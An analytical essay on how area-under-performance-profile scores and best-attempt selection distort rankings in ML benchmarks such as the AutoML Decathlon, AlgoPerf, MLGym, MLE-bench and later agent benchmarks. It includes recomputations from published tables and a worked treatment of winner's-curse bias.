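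Absolute scores, by contrast, have no meaning outside one leaderboard. The best score rose from 2.59 in the development phase to 6.58 in the final, mainly because the maximum possible score rose from 2.70 to 6.96. Eleven entries in the final scored 4.82, or 69% of the maximum, despite having the worst result on every task. Their results are identical on all ten tasks and look like default values for programs that failed, although the competition report gives no rule for failures.

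A more serious problem came from a task called HumanGait, on which two teams had an error of exactly zero. A ratio with zero in the denominator is undefined, so the organizers replaced zero with 0.0000001. They considered several other fixes, including dropping the task, and found that all reasonable choices gave the same winner.

The rest of the ranking was less secure. Team Freiburg-AutoML-Lab's error on HumanGait was 0.0000023, which is nearly perfect in practice but 23 times the value substituted for a zero error. Recomputing from the published table without HumanGait shrinks TrueFit's lead over Freiburg from 0.14 to about 0.01. TEG-AutoML, the other team with a perfect result on the task, drops from second place to fifth, and Team Paris-Saclay, which did very badly on it, rises from eighth to fourth.

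This is compatible with Dolan and Moré's guarantee. One task in ten can change the curve's height by at most 0.1, but the axis was 6.96 wide, so that task can change the area by up to 0.70, about twice the 0.34 gap between first and seventh place. On a full log scale, a task's influence depends on how far apart its results are. The best and worst results differ by 6.96 on the log axis for HumanGait, but by less than 0.01 for the image task SphericalTinyImageNet, where every entry got at least 97.9% of the pictures wrong.

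Roberts and colleagues prefer the area to an average rank, which penalizes a close tenth place as heavily as a distant one. TrueFit and Freiburg would have tied for first with an average rank of 4.4. Roberts and colleagues say the area reflects how far Freiburg was from the best solutions on HumanGait and on a task with images of proteins. The protein example is convincing, since Freiburg's error was 0.388 and the best was 0.019. The HumanGait example is less so, because Freiburg's result and the best one were both practically perfect.

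Using error rather than accuracy contributes to such effects. Accuracies of 98% and 99% have a ratio of 1.01, but the corresponding errors, 2% and 1%, have a ratio of 2. Either measure can be reasonable, and the two can rank the same methods differently.

### AlgoPerf: a low limit and no credit for failure

AlgoPerf, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), compares training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters as it learns. Each of its nine workloads pairs a dataset with a fixed network and a target for quality, and the result is the time an algorithm needs to reach the target on fixed hardware. This is closer to the original use of profiles. It differs from the Decathlon in nearly every other respect:

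| | AutoML Decathlon | AlgoPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Error after a limited time | Time to reach a target |
| Reference | Best entry on each task | Fastest submission on each workload |
| Axis | Logarithmic (base 10) | Linear |
| Limit | Largest ratio that occurred | A ratio of 4 |
| Failure | Finite error, apparently a default | No credit |
| Maximum | Depends on the results | 1 |

The linear axis and the limit of 4 are inferred from the scores published for 13 submissions in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026). Besides its main leaderboard, the paper provides one that counts training steps instead of time. Recomputing the step scores with these settings gives the leader 0.5252, compared with the published 0.5253, and gives every other submission a score within 0.002 of its published one.

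In this part of the benchmark, a submission has to use the same settings on all nine workloads. The winner, a version of an algorithm called Schedule-Free AdamW written in the PyTorch framework, scored 0.568. It missed the target on three workloads, which cost it 3/9, or 0.333, of the 0.432 that separates it from a perfect score. Slowness on the other six accounts for only the remaining quarter or so. (A perfect score was out of reach for everyone, because no submission reached the target on one of the image workloads.)

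The PyTorch version of Muon, a newer algorithm, came sixth with a score of 0.423. It reached only four targets but earned 95% of the available credit on them, while the winner earned 85% on the six it reached. Muon was therefore fast when it reached a target, but it often failed to reach one. The two profiles would show this difference, since Muon's curve starts high and flattens early, but the areas show only that the winner's is larger.

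A missed target scores zero, so where the targets are set has a large effect on the ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made all targets 10% easier, the winner fell to third place and the runner-up to seventh. A version of the algorithm AdEMAMix reached seven targets instead of three and rose from twelfth place to second. With targets 12% easier, Muon came first.

They caution that loosening the targets by 10% doesn't make every workload easier by the same amount. A baseline algorithm reached the easier target on one workload in about 5% of the time it had needed for the original target, and on another in about 75%. Still, the leaderboard at the original targets didn't show that the twelfth-placed submission was close to so many of them.

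When one algorithm is very fast, the others can score almost as if they had failed. On a workload for predicting properties of molecules, Muon needed 11% of the time budget. An algorithm called Lion also reached the target, using 43% of the budget, but its ratio was 3.9, so it earned only about 3% of the credit. On the leaderboard for steps, its ratio was 4.3 and it earned no credit.

Removing Muon's PyTorch version from the step-based table reproduces Gould and Scott's reversal with real training algorithms. With Muon present, the original Schedule-Free AdamW is third with 0.446 and the NAdamW baseline is fourth with 0.442. Without Muon, their recomputed scores are 0.486 and 0.495, which puts NAdamW ahead. Most of the change comes from the molecule workload, where the difference between their ratios shrinks from 0.65 to 0.32 once Muon no longer sets the reference. On the main leaderboard,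 which uses time, their scores are further apart, so removing Muon doesn't change their order.

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) uses AlgoPerf's area score both to compare algorithms and to choose the best settings for each one, and points out that the score depends on the set being compared. Settings chosen this way might not have scored best if they had been compared with different ones.

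## MLGym's area scores recomputed from its published tables

Nathani and colleagues give each of their five models from 2024 two areas, one for best attempts and one for best submissions. No model's best submission beats its best attempt on any task, so its submission area should be no larger than its attempt area. For three of the five models, it is larger. The area rises from 1.150 for attempts to 1.176 for submissions for o1-preview, from 1.015 to 1.039 for Llama 3.1, and from 1.000 to 1.029 for GPT-4o. It falls for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.142 to 1.135) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.140 to 1.125). The paper also publishes the raw scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation and find the cause.

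### The formula and its penalty

On most MLGym tasks, a higher score is better, so Nathani and colleagues invert the usual performance ratio and divide the highest score among all models by each model's own score. On CIFAR-10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored 0.895 and o1-preview's scored 0.857, so o1-preview's ratio is 0.895 / 0.857 = 1.044.

The profile ρ(τ) is the share of the 13 tasks on which the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is at most τ. The printed formula for the area is

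AUP = ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ = τ_max,

where τ_max is the smallest τ at which every model's curve has reached 1.

A model that produces no valid solution on a task, or fails to beat the baseline, counts as "infeasible" and receives 1.05 times the baseline's ratio. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt on Breakout scored 35.0, below the baseline of 48.8, while the best model reached 71.4. The baseline's ratio is 71.4 / 48.8 = 1.46, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 1.54, as it would for any score that didn't beat the baseline. The rule applies to nine of the 65 best attempts and ten of the 65 best submissions.

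### Recovering the published values

On a logarithmic axis that includes every ratio, the area under a model's performance profile equals the length of the axis minus the model's mean log ratio. If MLGym's areas were computed this way, adding each model's mean log ratio to its published area should give the same number for every model.

| Model | Mean log ratio, attempts | Published area | Sum | Mean log ratio, submissions | Published area | Sum |
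|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.049 | 1.150 | 1.199 | 0.022 | 1.176 | 1.198 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.057 | 1.142 | 1.199 | 0.064 | 1.135 | 1.199 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.059 | 1.140 | 1.199 | 0.075 | 1.125 | 1.200 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.184 | 1.015 | 1.199 | 0.160 | 1.039 | 1.199 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 1.000 | 1.198 | 0.170 | 1.029 | 1.199 |

All ten sums lie between 1.198 and 1.200, and most of the variation comes from rounding in the published figures. A published area is therefore about 1.199 minus the mean log ratio. This agreement also confirms that the penalty works as described, because the sums would not agree so closely if infeasible results were treated differently.

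The printed integral can't produce these values. It starts at τ = 1, which on a base-10 logarithmic axis means a result ten times worse than the best, so every result within a factor of ten of the best counts the same as the best. Among the best attempts, only Llama 3.1's and GPT-4o's on Blotto fall outside that factor, so the other three models would tie. All the best submissions fall within it, so all five models would tie on that measure. Starting the integral at 0, where the ratio is 1, gives the published numbers.

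Starting the integral at 1 would be correct for plain ratios, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* does this in AlgoPerf's score. The 1 in MLGym's formula may be left over from a definition of this kind. *LLM-First Search* (2025), a later paper on letting a language model guide its own search for solutions, prints the same integral from 1 with base-10 log ratios.

The upper limit, τ_max, doesn't match its printed definition either. By that definition, it would be the largest log ratio, which is 1.127 for attempts and 0.780 for submissions, both from Llama 3.1 on Blotto. The published areas instead fit a single limit of about 1.2 for both, which is also the last value marked on the horizontal axis of the published curves.

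Departing from the definition helped here. With a start at 0 and the limits as defined, o1-preview would have scored 1.078 for attempts and 0.757 for submissions, and every other model would have shown a similar fall. The shorter axis alone would have taken 0.347 off every model's area, more than o1-preview's total fall of 0.321. A reader might have mistaken the drop for a large loss of good solutions.

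### Why o1-preview's area rises

The two areas share a limit, but comparing them also requires a common reference, which they lack. On each task, Nathani and colleagues divide attempts by the best attempt of any model and submissions by the best submission of any model. If the strongest model on a task submits something worse than its best attempt, the submission reference drops and every other model moves closer to it.

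On Blotto, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored 0.576, but its best submission scored only 0.228, so o1-preview led on submissions with 0.247. The ratio of 0.576 to o1-preview's best attempt, 0.248, is 2.32, which gives a log ratio of 0.366. For submissions, o1-preview's score is the reference, so its ratio is 1 and its log ratio is 0. Switching from attempts to submissions on this task therefore adds 0.366 / 13 = 0.028 to o1-preview's area, although its score falls slightly, from 0.248 to 0.247.

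o1-preview's best submission is worse than its best attempt on six tasks and equal to it on the other seven. The six declines reduce its area by only about 0.002. MS-COCO adds slightly to the area, even though o1-preview failed to beat the baseline there with either its attempts or its submissions. The best captioning score, which serves as the reference, is 0.298 among attempts but 0.294 among submissions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not submit its best solution. The lower reference is closer to the baseline, which reduces o1-preview's penalty.

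The areas of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o rise for the same reason. The lower Blotto reference adds 0.028 to every model's area, so it also hides most of the losses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two models whose areas fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 60% of its Blotto score, but its log ratio on that task rose only from 0 to 0.035 because the reference fell too.

### One reference for both records

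The comparison becomes valid if the best attempts serve as the reference for submissions as well. For a single task on a full logarithmic axis,

log (reference / submission) − log (reference / attempt) = log (attempt / submission),

and the reference has dropped out. The corrected difference between a model's two areas is simply the average, over the 13 tasks, of the log of its best attempt divided by its best submission. Results below the baseline still receive the penalty.

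| Model | Published change in area | Corrected loss | Average factor | Corrected loss without Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.015 | 0.045 | 1.11 | 0.011 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.007 | 0.035 | 1.08 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.024 | 0.004 | 1.01 | 0.003 |
| o1-preview | +0.026 | 0.002 | 1.005 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | +0.029 | 0.0004 | 1.001 | 0.0004 |

In the corrected figures, all five models score lower on best submission than on best attempt. Raising 10 to the power of this loss converts it to a ratio. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10^0.045 is about 1.11, so its best attempts were about 1.11 times as good as its best submissions, taking the geometric mean over the tasks. The corrected figures still compare the best results from four runs, so the average loss within a run could be considerably larger.

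Changing the reference lowers every submission area by 0.029, so the order of the five models by submission area doesn't change and still matches their order by attempt area. Only conclusions drawn from comparing the two columns need correcting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss is almost zero in the published figures, but five times as large after the correction.

The correction also affects a claim about cost. Nathani and colleagues recommend Gemini 1.5 Pro as the best balance of price and performance because it reached 99% of o1-preview's area at about a ninth of the cost. The 99% compares areas for best attempts, where the difference of 0.010 means that Gemini 1.5 Pro's attempts were about 2% worse on average. Its submissions were about 13% worse. The lower price may still justify that, but a buyer who receives only the submission would give up more performance than the 99% implies.

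A percentage of an area is a poor way to express the gap between models. The area includes the length of the axis, so a longer axis brings all the models' percentages closer together. On the published scale, GPT-4o reaches 87% of o1-preview's area for best attempts, though its results are on average 1.41 times worse. If the axis were one unit longer, GPT-4o would reach 93% with the same results.

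### What the penalty hides

The rule for infeasible results gives every failure on a task the same ratio. This keeps one very bad score from dominating a model's average and ensures that a failure ranks below any result that beats the baseline. In the Mountain Car task, where a program learns to drive a car up a hill, the baseline scored 33.8. Llama 3.1 scored 18.7 and GPT-4o scored −215.8, but both received a ratio of 2.99.

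The area can therefore understate how much an agent loses between its best attempt and its best submission. For image captions on MS-COCO, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored 0.298 and its best submission 0.125, which is worse by a factor of 2.38, or 0.377 on the log scale. Because 0.125 is below the baseline of 0.279, the penalty applies, and the area reflects a factor of only 1.12, or 0.050. A submission of 0.27 would have had the same effect. On Breakout, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 35.0 to 17.7, but the area reflects no loss because both scores were below the baseline.

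If the actual ratios replace the penalties on these two tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average loss rises from 0.035 to 0.083, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.21. Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss stays at 0.045, so Claude replaces it as the model that lost most. Which figure is better for Claude depends on the purpose. The penalty suits someone who would discard anything worse than the baseline, however much worse it is. Someone who wants to know how badly an agent damages its own work needs the actual ratio.

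The penalty even decides which model comes first on best attempts. Three of the five models scored below the baseline on MS-COCO, including o1-preview with 0.135 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 0.131, and the penalty spared them most of the cost. With actual ratios throughout, the mean log ratio would be 0.067 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.072 for o1-preview and 0.083 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly in the lead. (The other two models each have a task without any valid solution, so they have no actual ratio to use there.)

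How much a failure lowers the area score also depends on how far the baseline is from the best model's result, which has little to do with how serious the failure is. Llama 3.1 never produced a valid solution in language modeling, but this lowered its area score by only 0.092 because the baseline was fairly close to the best result. In the maze task, o1-preview scored 35.0, more than twice the baseline of 15.7, but its area score fell by 0.142 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.6. A failure in the maze would have lowered it by 0.511. AlgoPerf's rule is harsher because it gives no credit for a missed target, but it deducts the same amount for a failure on every task.

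### Scores near zero and below it

A ratio of scores makes sense only if a score of zero means "none" of what is measured. Running time and accuracy have such a zero, but the average reward in a game doesn't. MLGym's baseline strategy for Blotto scores −0.248. Dividing the best attempt by it gives 0.576 / −0.248 = −2.32, which has no logarithm because it is negative. If any model had failed to beat the baseline on Blotto, the rule would have assigned it 1.05 times this number, and its area would have been undefined.

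Even a strategy that beats the baseline can have this problem. A reward of −0.1 would be a real improvement and would count as feasible, but the ratio would also be negative, at −5.76. A program that compared the raw ratios with a limit, without first taking logarithms, would count the strategy as one of the best, because −5.76 is smaller than any limit. That would be worse than failing. All five models happened to score above zero on Blotto, and the only negative result elsewhere, GPT-4o's on Mountain Car, was subject to the penalty.

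Scores just above zero have defined but very large ratios. Llama 3.1's best attempt on Blotto, a simple game against a fixed opponent, scored 0.043, which gives a ratio of 13.4. The log of that ratio, 1.127, is 47% of the sum of Llama 3.1's log ratios over all 13 tasks, so Blotto alone accounts for nearly half of its shortfall on attempts. For o1-preview, the share is 57%. Tiny differences near zero also have large effects. Llama 3.1's Blotto score fell from 0.043 on its best attempt to 0.041 on its best submission, possibly by chance, and this lowered its area score more than the two percentage points of accuracy it lost on CIFAR-10.

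Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second place also depends on Blotto. Over the other 12 tasks, its best attempts have a mean log ratio of 0.062, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.033 and o1-preview at 0.023. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also ahead on submissions, with 0.044 to Claude's 0.066.

Adding 1 to every Blotto reward is less drastic than removing the task but has a similar effect. It leaves the strategies and their order unchanged and makes every ratio positive. Llama 3.1's ratio drops from 13.4 to 1.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro takes second place on attempts. Dividing by the best score removes each metric's unit, but the tasks' weights still depend on where each metric has its zero.

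The loss figures need the same caution, because Blotto accounts for 77% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's corrected loss and 88% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Without Blotto, their average losses shrink to factors of 1.03 and 1.01. Both models did lose a good strategy in that game, but the size of that loss relative to a loss of accuracy depends on where Blotto's score scale places zero.

### Areas from different comparisons

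Later benchmarks have adopted the score, and their results show that an area means little outside its own comparison. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) tests eight models from 2024 and early 2025 on 50 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and uses the better of two runs per task. It reports both the area and the share of human competitors that each model beats. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the eight, beat almost the same share of people on image tasks (42.8%) as on tables of data (42.6%), but its area was 1.915 on the image tasks and 0.798 on the tables. The other models' areas were also larger on the image tasks, as they would be if the two groups' axes had different lengths.

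Even within a group, the two measures can give very different rankings. On tabular data, DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest area of all eight models, 0.678, though it beat the second-highest share of people, 38.1%. GPT-4o-mini beat only 15.4% but has an area of 0.724. One or two tasks with very large ratios could cause this, as Blotto did in MLGym.

Cai and colleagues' work on training small models for MLGym reports different areas for the same model in different tables. The untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averages 0.89 in the main comparison and 1.02 in a later one. The 1.02 is the mean of 1.58, 0.63 and 0.85 from three evaluation seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. All four models in the later comparison score between 1.58 and 1.75 on the first seed and between 0.55 and 0.64 on the second. The length of the axis probably changed from seed to seed, since all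 four models are unlikely to have done so much worse on the same seed. That change would explain most of the reported standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.51.

Differences between two models' areas on the same axis are safer to use. In the main comparison, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's area from 0.892 to 0.973, which Cai and colleagues report as a gain of 9.1%. If the axis includes every ratio, the difference of 0.081 means that results became about 1.21 times better on average. A longer axis wouldn't change that factor, but it would lower the percentage gain, to 4.3% if the axis were one unit longer.

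## MLE-bench and its successors: choosing which solution to hand in

MLGym agents can look up their test score before they submit. This is rarely possible outside a benchmark, because the test stands for future data that nobody has labeled yet. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) hides the test score, so the agent has to choose its submission using a score it computes itself. Even if it saves every version, it can still submit one that is worse than its best.

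### Kaggle competitions without a leaderboard

MLE-bench, developed by Chan and colleagues at OpenAI, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. They rated 22 as Low complexity (an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours), 38 as Medium and 15 as High (more than ten hours). The agent has 24 hours to train a model and write a file of predictions for the test items. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so in those cases the developers usually set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set.

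In a live competition, people can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard, while a private leaderboard decides the medals. The MLE-bench agent can use a server to check whether its file is valid as often as it likes, but the server returns no score. To compare its own versions, the agent has to hold back some training data as a validation set. Chan and colleagues grade the submission against the private leaderboard because they found that people's Kaggle entries sometimes overfit to the public one, a mistake that agents also make.

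The main result is the medal rate, the percentage of runs whose submission would have won at least a bronze medal. Bronze requires placing in the top 10% if a competition has 1,000 or more teams, and in the top 40% if it has fewer than 250. A tiny difference in score can decide whether a run counts as a success.

### From 2024 to 2026

In MLE-bench's first results, now dated, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of runs and GPT-4o in 8.7%, both using AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o's rate rose to 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's with a single run, when it had six runs at each competition and needed a medal in only one. Chan and colleagues call each run an attempt, but they grade only what the run handed in, so the 17.0% is a pass@6 over submissions.

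A person who ran GPT-4o six times would probably not have won medals in 17.0% of competitions, because only the hidden scores show which of the six submissions deserves a medal. GPT-4o must also have won repeatedly in a few competitions and almost never in the rest. With an 8.7% chance in every competition, six runs would have won at least one medal in 42% of them.

The benchmark is still widely used, and *ScienceFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto protocol for machine-learning engineering agents. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, reached 31.6% on the full set with OpenAI's o3, with 55.0% on the Low competitions, 22.0% on Medium and 21.7% on High. Results were still uneven across competitions. Over 20 runs of each of the 22 Low competitions, the agent never won a medal in five competitions and won one in at least 90% of runs in seven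 others.

*MARS* (2026) lists newer results from the official leaderboard, led by 42.2% for a harness called ML-Master 2.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 40.0% for Leeroo with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Every percentage in the list is a multiple of 1/45, which fits three runs of each of the 15 High competitions, so the scores probably don't cover the full set. Leeroo handed in a valid file in 40.0% of runs and won a medal with every one, so it missed medals only in runs where it handed in no valid file. ML-Master 2.0 handed in a valid file in 93.3% of runs but won a medal with fewer than half of them.

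### Agents as search

Toledo and colleagues describe an agent as a search through candidate solutions. Each candidate is a program, and the search starts from an empty or simple one. At every step, a search policy picks one or more candidates, an operator turns them into a new one, and the harness records the new candidate's validation score. The search ends when time runs out or the number of candidates reaches a limit, and the agent submits the candidate with the highest validation score.

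The operators are mostly requests to a language model. "Draft" produces a first solution, "debug" repairs a broken one, "improve" changes a working one, and "crossover" combines two. The validation score comes from five-fold cross-validation. The program trains on four fifths of the training data, tests on the remaining fifth, repeats this for each fifth, and averages the five scores.

AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it nearly always works on the highest-scoring candidate. Toledo and colleagues compared it with Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to rarely visited branches, and with an evolutionary policy, which keeps a population of candidates and replaces the weakest. They tested all three policies, mainly with DeepSeek-R1, on MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 Low competitions.

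With AIDE's own operators, the more elaborate policies brought no advantage. Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators that ask for simple solutions first and complex ones later, and show the model only the parts of the record relevant to the current step. Under the same greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% (39.6% in the paper's summary) to 45.5%. Tree search added another point or two, and the best combination reached 47.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the agent changes a solution, and less from how it chooses which one to change. Similarly, in *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six agents on 18 research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search.

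Removing AIDE's memory, a running summary of earlier designs and scores, barely changed its medal rate. In MLGym, by contrast, Nathani and colleagues credited a memory tool with helping agents return to their best configuration. The two findings are compatible because AIDE's harness stores every candidate with its score and picks the final one itself, so a solution isn't lost if the model forgets it.

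The underlying software mattered as much as the agent's design. Running AIDE with o1-preview on the paper's own infrastructure raised its medal rate from the published 35.2% to 45.9%, a larger gain than the increase from 39.6% to 47.7% from changing the agent's design.

### What choosing by validation score costs

Since the harness saves everything, Toledo and colleagues could grade every candidate on the test set afterward and ask what a better choice would have gained. They compared three set-ups. In the first, which is the normal one, validation scores guide both the search and the final choice. In the second, validation scores guide the search, but the submission is the candidate with the best test score. In the third, test scores guide both.

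Choosing only the final candidate by test score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. This is more than the whole gain from new operators and better search. Using test scores throughout gave the following gains over the normal set-up:

| Agent | Gain from test scores throughout (points) | Part recovered by the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE's operators, greedy | 16.6 | More than 60% |
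| New operators, greedy | 15.0 | More than 60% |
| New operators, evolutionary | 12.4 | All |
| New operators, tree search | 9.4 | All |

A misleading validation score harms greedy search more than the other two policies, because greedy search builds its next steps on whichever candidate looks best. The other two search more widely, so they usually produce a good candidate, and the only difficulty is recognizing it.

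The 9 to 13 points are within-run loss, measured in medals. If a submission wins a medal, the candidate with the best test score in that run wins one too, so the difference between the two rates is the share of runs in which the agent found a medal-winning candidate but submitted one that didn't win a medal. With tree search, about 47% of runs won a medal and roughly another 9% could have, so the agent submitted the wrong candidate in about one in six of the runs where it had found a medal-winning one.

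More search time makes it harder to choose which solution to submit. Over AIDE's 24 hours, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) also extended the search to 90 hours, with ten runs per competition. Tree search began to worsen after about 50 hours. The greedy agent with the new operators peaked at about 53% and then declined too, although its validation scores were still climbing.

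One remedy is to hand in several candidates. When Toledo and colleagues took the three with the highest validation scores and counted only the one that did best on the test set, performance rose by 10%. They don't say whether this means percentage points. If it does, three submissions recover most of the loss, and the right candidate is usually near the top of the agent's own list. A user would still need a way to tell which of the three it is, such as testing them on fresh data.

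### Why the highest of many scores is too high

Only part of the 9 to 13 points is a real loss. The candidate with the best test score scored so well partly because it happened to suit this particular test set, so on average it would score lower on a new one.

The effect is easiest to see when all of an agent's attempts are equally good. Suppose each measured score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest measured score then exceeds the true score by an average of 1.03σ for 4 attempts, 1.54σ for 10 and 2.25σ for 50.

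For a classifier that is right 85% of the time, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy on n test items is √(0.85 × 0.15 / n). With 10,000 items, this is 0.36 percentage points, and with 500 items, 1.60 points. The expected accuracy of the apparent winner is then:

| Equally good attempts | Excess over the truth | 10,000 test items | 500 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
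| 4 | 1.03σ | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 85.8% | 88.6% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts. For 500 attempts, the most that AIDE may generate in an MLE-bench run, it is about 3.04σ, or 1.1 points with 10,000 items. The size of the test set matters more. An excess of 0.8 points may not change anyone's opinion of a model, but 3.6 points could easily determine whether it wins a medal.

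These figures overstate the effect in one respect, because all the attempts face the same test items. If the test set happens to contain many easy pictures, every attempt scores too high by about the same amount. This shared error doesn't change how the attempts rank, and it is as likely to lower the winning score as to raise it. Only the part of the error that differs between attempts produces the bias. If the errors of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

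Successive versions of one program often make nearly the same mistakes. If two classifiers with 85% accuracy were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 25.5% of the items. If this happens on only 6.4% of the items, the correlation between their errors is 0.75 and the excess is half as large as for unrelated classifiers, about 0.4 points for 50 attempts and 10,000 items.

Real differences in quality between attempts also shrink the winner's expected excess. If the attempts' true scores vary twice as much as the measurement error, the winner ranks first mainly because it is better, and the expected excess is about 45% of the value in the table.

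The same arithmetic applies to the validation score an agent uses to choose its submission. Because the submission has the highest of many validation scores, that score is probably too high. Its test score doesn't have this bias, as long as the test set played no part in the choice. A gap between the two scores would therefore appear and widen as the number of candidates grew, even if no candidate were tailored to the validation data.

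Chance variation in test scores also distorts comparisons between the best attempt and the submission. If an agent makes 50 equally good attempts with independent errors on 10,000 test items, it loses nothing by submitting any one of them. But an evaluator who compares the best test score with the submission's would report an average within-run loss of 0.8 points. Choosing the best candidate on one half of the test items and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

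### Who sees the test score, and who keeps the best solution

Designs from 2026 differ on both points. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents and people develop solutions to the same Kaggle competitions. *When Agents Slow Down* follows long runs on 14 open-ended problems from four benchmarks. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours for each of 29 machine-learning research tasks.

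| Design | Score the agent sees | Who keeps the best solution | Main reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Only its own validation score | The agent or its harness | Test result of the submission |
| Yan and colleagues | Test score, without limit | The agent; the researchers also record every version | Best test score of any version |
| *When Agents Slow Down* | Official score of every attempt | The agent; the harness logs all scores | Best score so far |
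| Bespoke Labs | Official validation score of every attempt | The harness | Hidden test score of the best attempt by validation, averaged over time |

Yan and colleagues run agents on seven Kaggle competitions and score them with MLE-bench's grading software, but without its rule that hides the score from the agent. They tell the agent that grading is "Local, unlimited, not rate-limited" and give it the command to run the grader. In Toledo and colleagues' terms, test scores can guide both the search and the final choice. The results table gives each run's best valid score, so it reports a best attempt selected on the test set. This score may be higher than that of the solution the agent left in place when its 12 hours ended, and higher than the best attempt would score on new data.

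This access matters when Yan and colleagues rank agents against human contestants, who saw at most a few public scores a day. It matters less for their main experiment, which compared runs of the coding agent Codex with and without a page of advice drawn from human practice, because both groups had the same access. Repeating a run changed its score by about 0.01, while the advice raised the score from 0.371 to 0.429 in one competition and from 0.545 to 0.877 in another. Even the largest gain expected from picking the best score by luck could hardly explain increases of that size.

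Unlimited grading didn't guarantee a good result either, because an agent can't choose a good solution that it never produced. The score of 0.545 without the advice is an AUC, on which random guessing gets 0.5.

The number of gradings can also overstate how many chances an agent had to be lucky, because grading the same predictions again doesn't raise the maximum. One Codex run contained 1,290 graded saves, but only 16 versions remained after Yan and colleagues merged consecutive saves with identical code.

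The automatic judge in *When Agents Slow Down* returns feedback on individual test cases along with each score. The harness logs every score and also grades the final state. These scores are enough to measure within-run loss for each run, but the analysis uses the best score so far, which can never fall.

Whether that record overstates the agent's ability depends on the task. Several of the problems are puzzles such as job-shop scheduling, in which the program must schedule jobs on machines so that they finish early. The judge is deterministic, so the best score so far accurately reflects the quality of the program's schedules for the cases tested. It can still overstate how well the program would do on new cases, because the agent has tuned the program to the judge's feedback.

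The paper converts the record into Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses as in chess. It proves that the best of n independent attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m), so independent attempts gain 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in their number. The proof requires only that the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so it would also hold for 1,000 copies of the same solution with random errors in their scores. A rising best-so-far curve is therefore evidence of better solutions only if the scoring is accurate, which is why the deterministic judge matters so much here.

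Bespoke Labs separates the two scores again. After each attempt, the harness saves a copy of the solution and shows the agent its validation score and the time remaining. Whenever an attempt sets a new validation record, the harness also scores it on hidden tests without telling the agent the result. Because the copies are saved, an agent that overwrites its best solution or breaks its files in the last hour doesn't lose that solution, unless a worse one scored higher on validation.

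The hidden-test curve shows when this happens. In one run by Claude Fable 5.1, on a task about speeding up a language model, the hidden score dropped after the validation score reached a new high. The difference between the highest and final points of such a curve is a lower bound on how far the final choice fell short of the best attempt on the hidden tests, because the harness doesn't run those tests on attempts that set no validation record, and one of those attempts might have scored higher.

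The leaderboard uses neither the highest nor the final point. It converts each score to a reward, on a scale where a trivial baseline usually gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5, and averages the hidden-test reward over the run, weighted by time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / T,

where rᵢ is the reward during interval i, Δtᵢ is the interval's length and T is the total time. The name stands for "area under the AutoResearch curve". An agent that reaches 0.5 after one hour and stays there gets 0.5 × 23/24 = 0.48. Another that has nothing until hour 8 and then holds 0.6 gets 0.40, although it delivers the better solution. The ranking can depend on when the clock stops: GPT-6 Astra is ahead for about the first three hours, and Fable 5.1 narrowly leads on AUARC by hour 22.

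Bespoke Labs also compares each model's area for validation with its area for the hidden tests, and warns that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. Some gap is likely anyway, because the validation curve consists of record scores. Across models, the number of attempts correlated only weakly with success on the hidden tests (−0.26), so any luck from making more attempts did not carry over to them.

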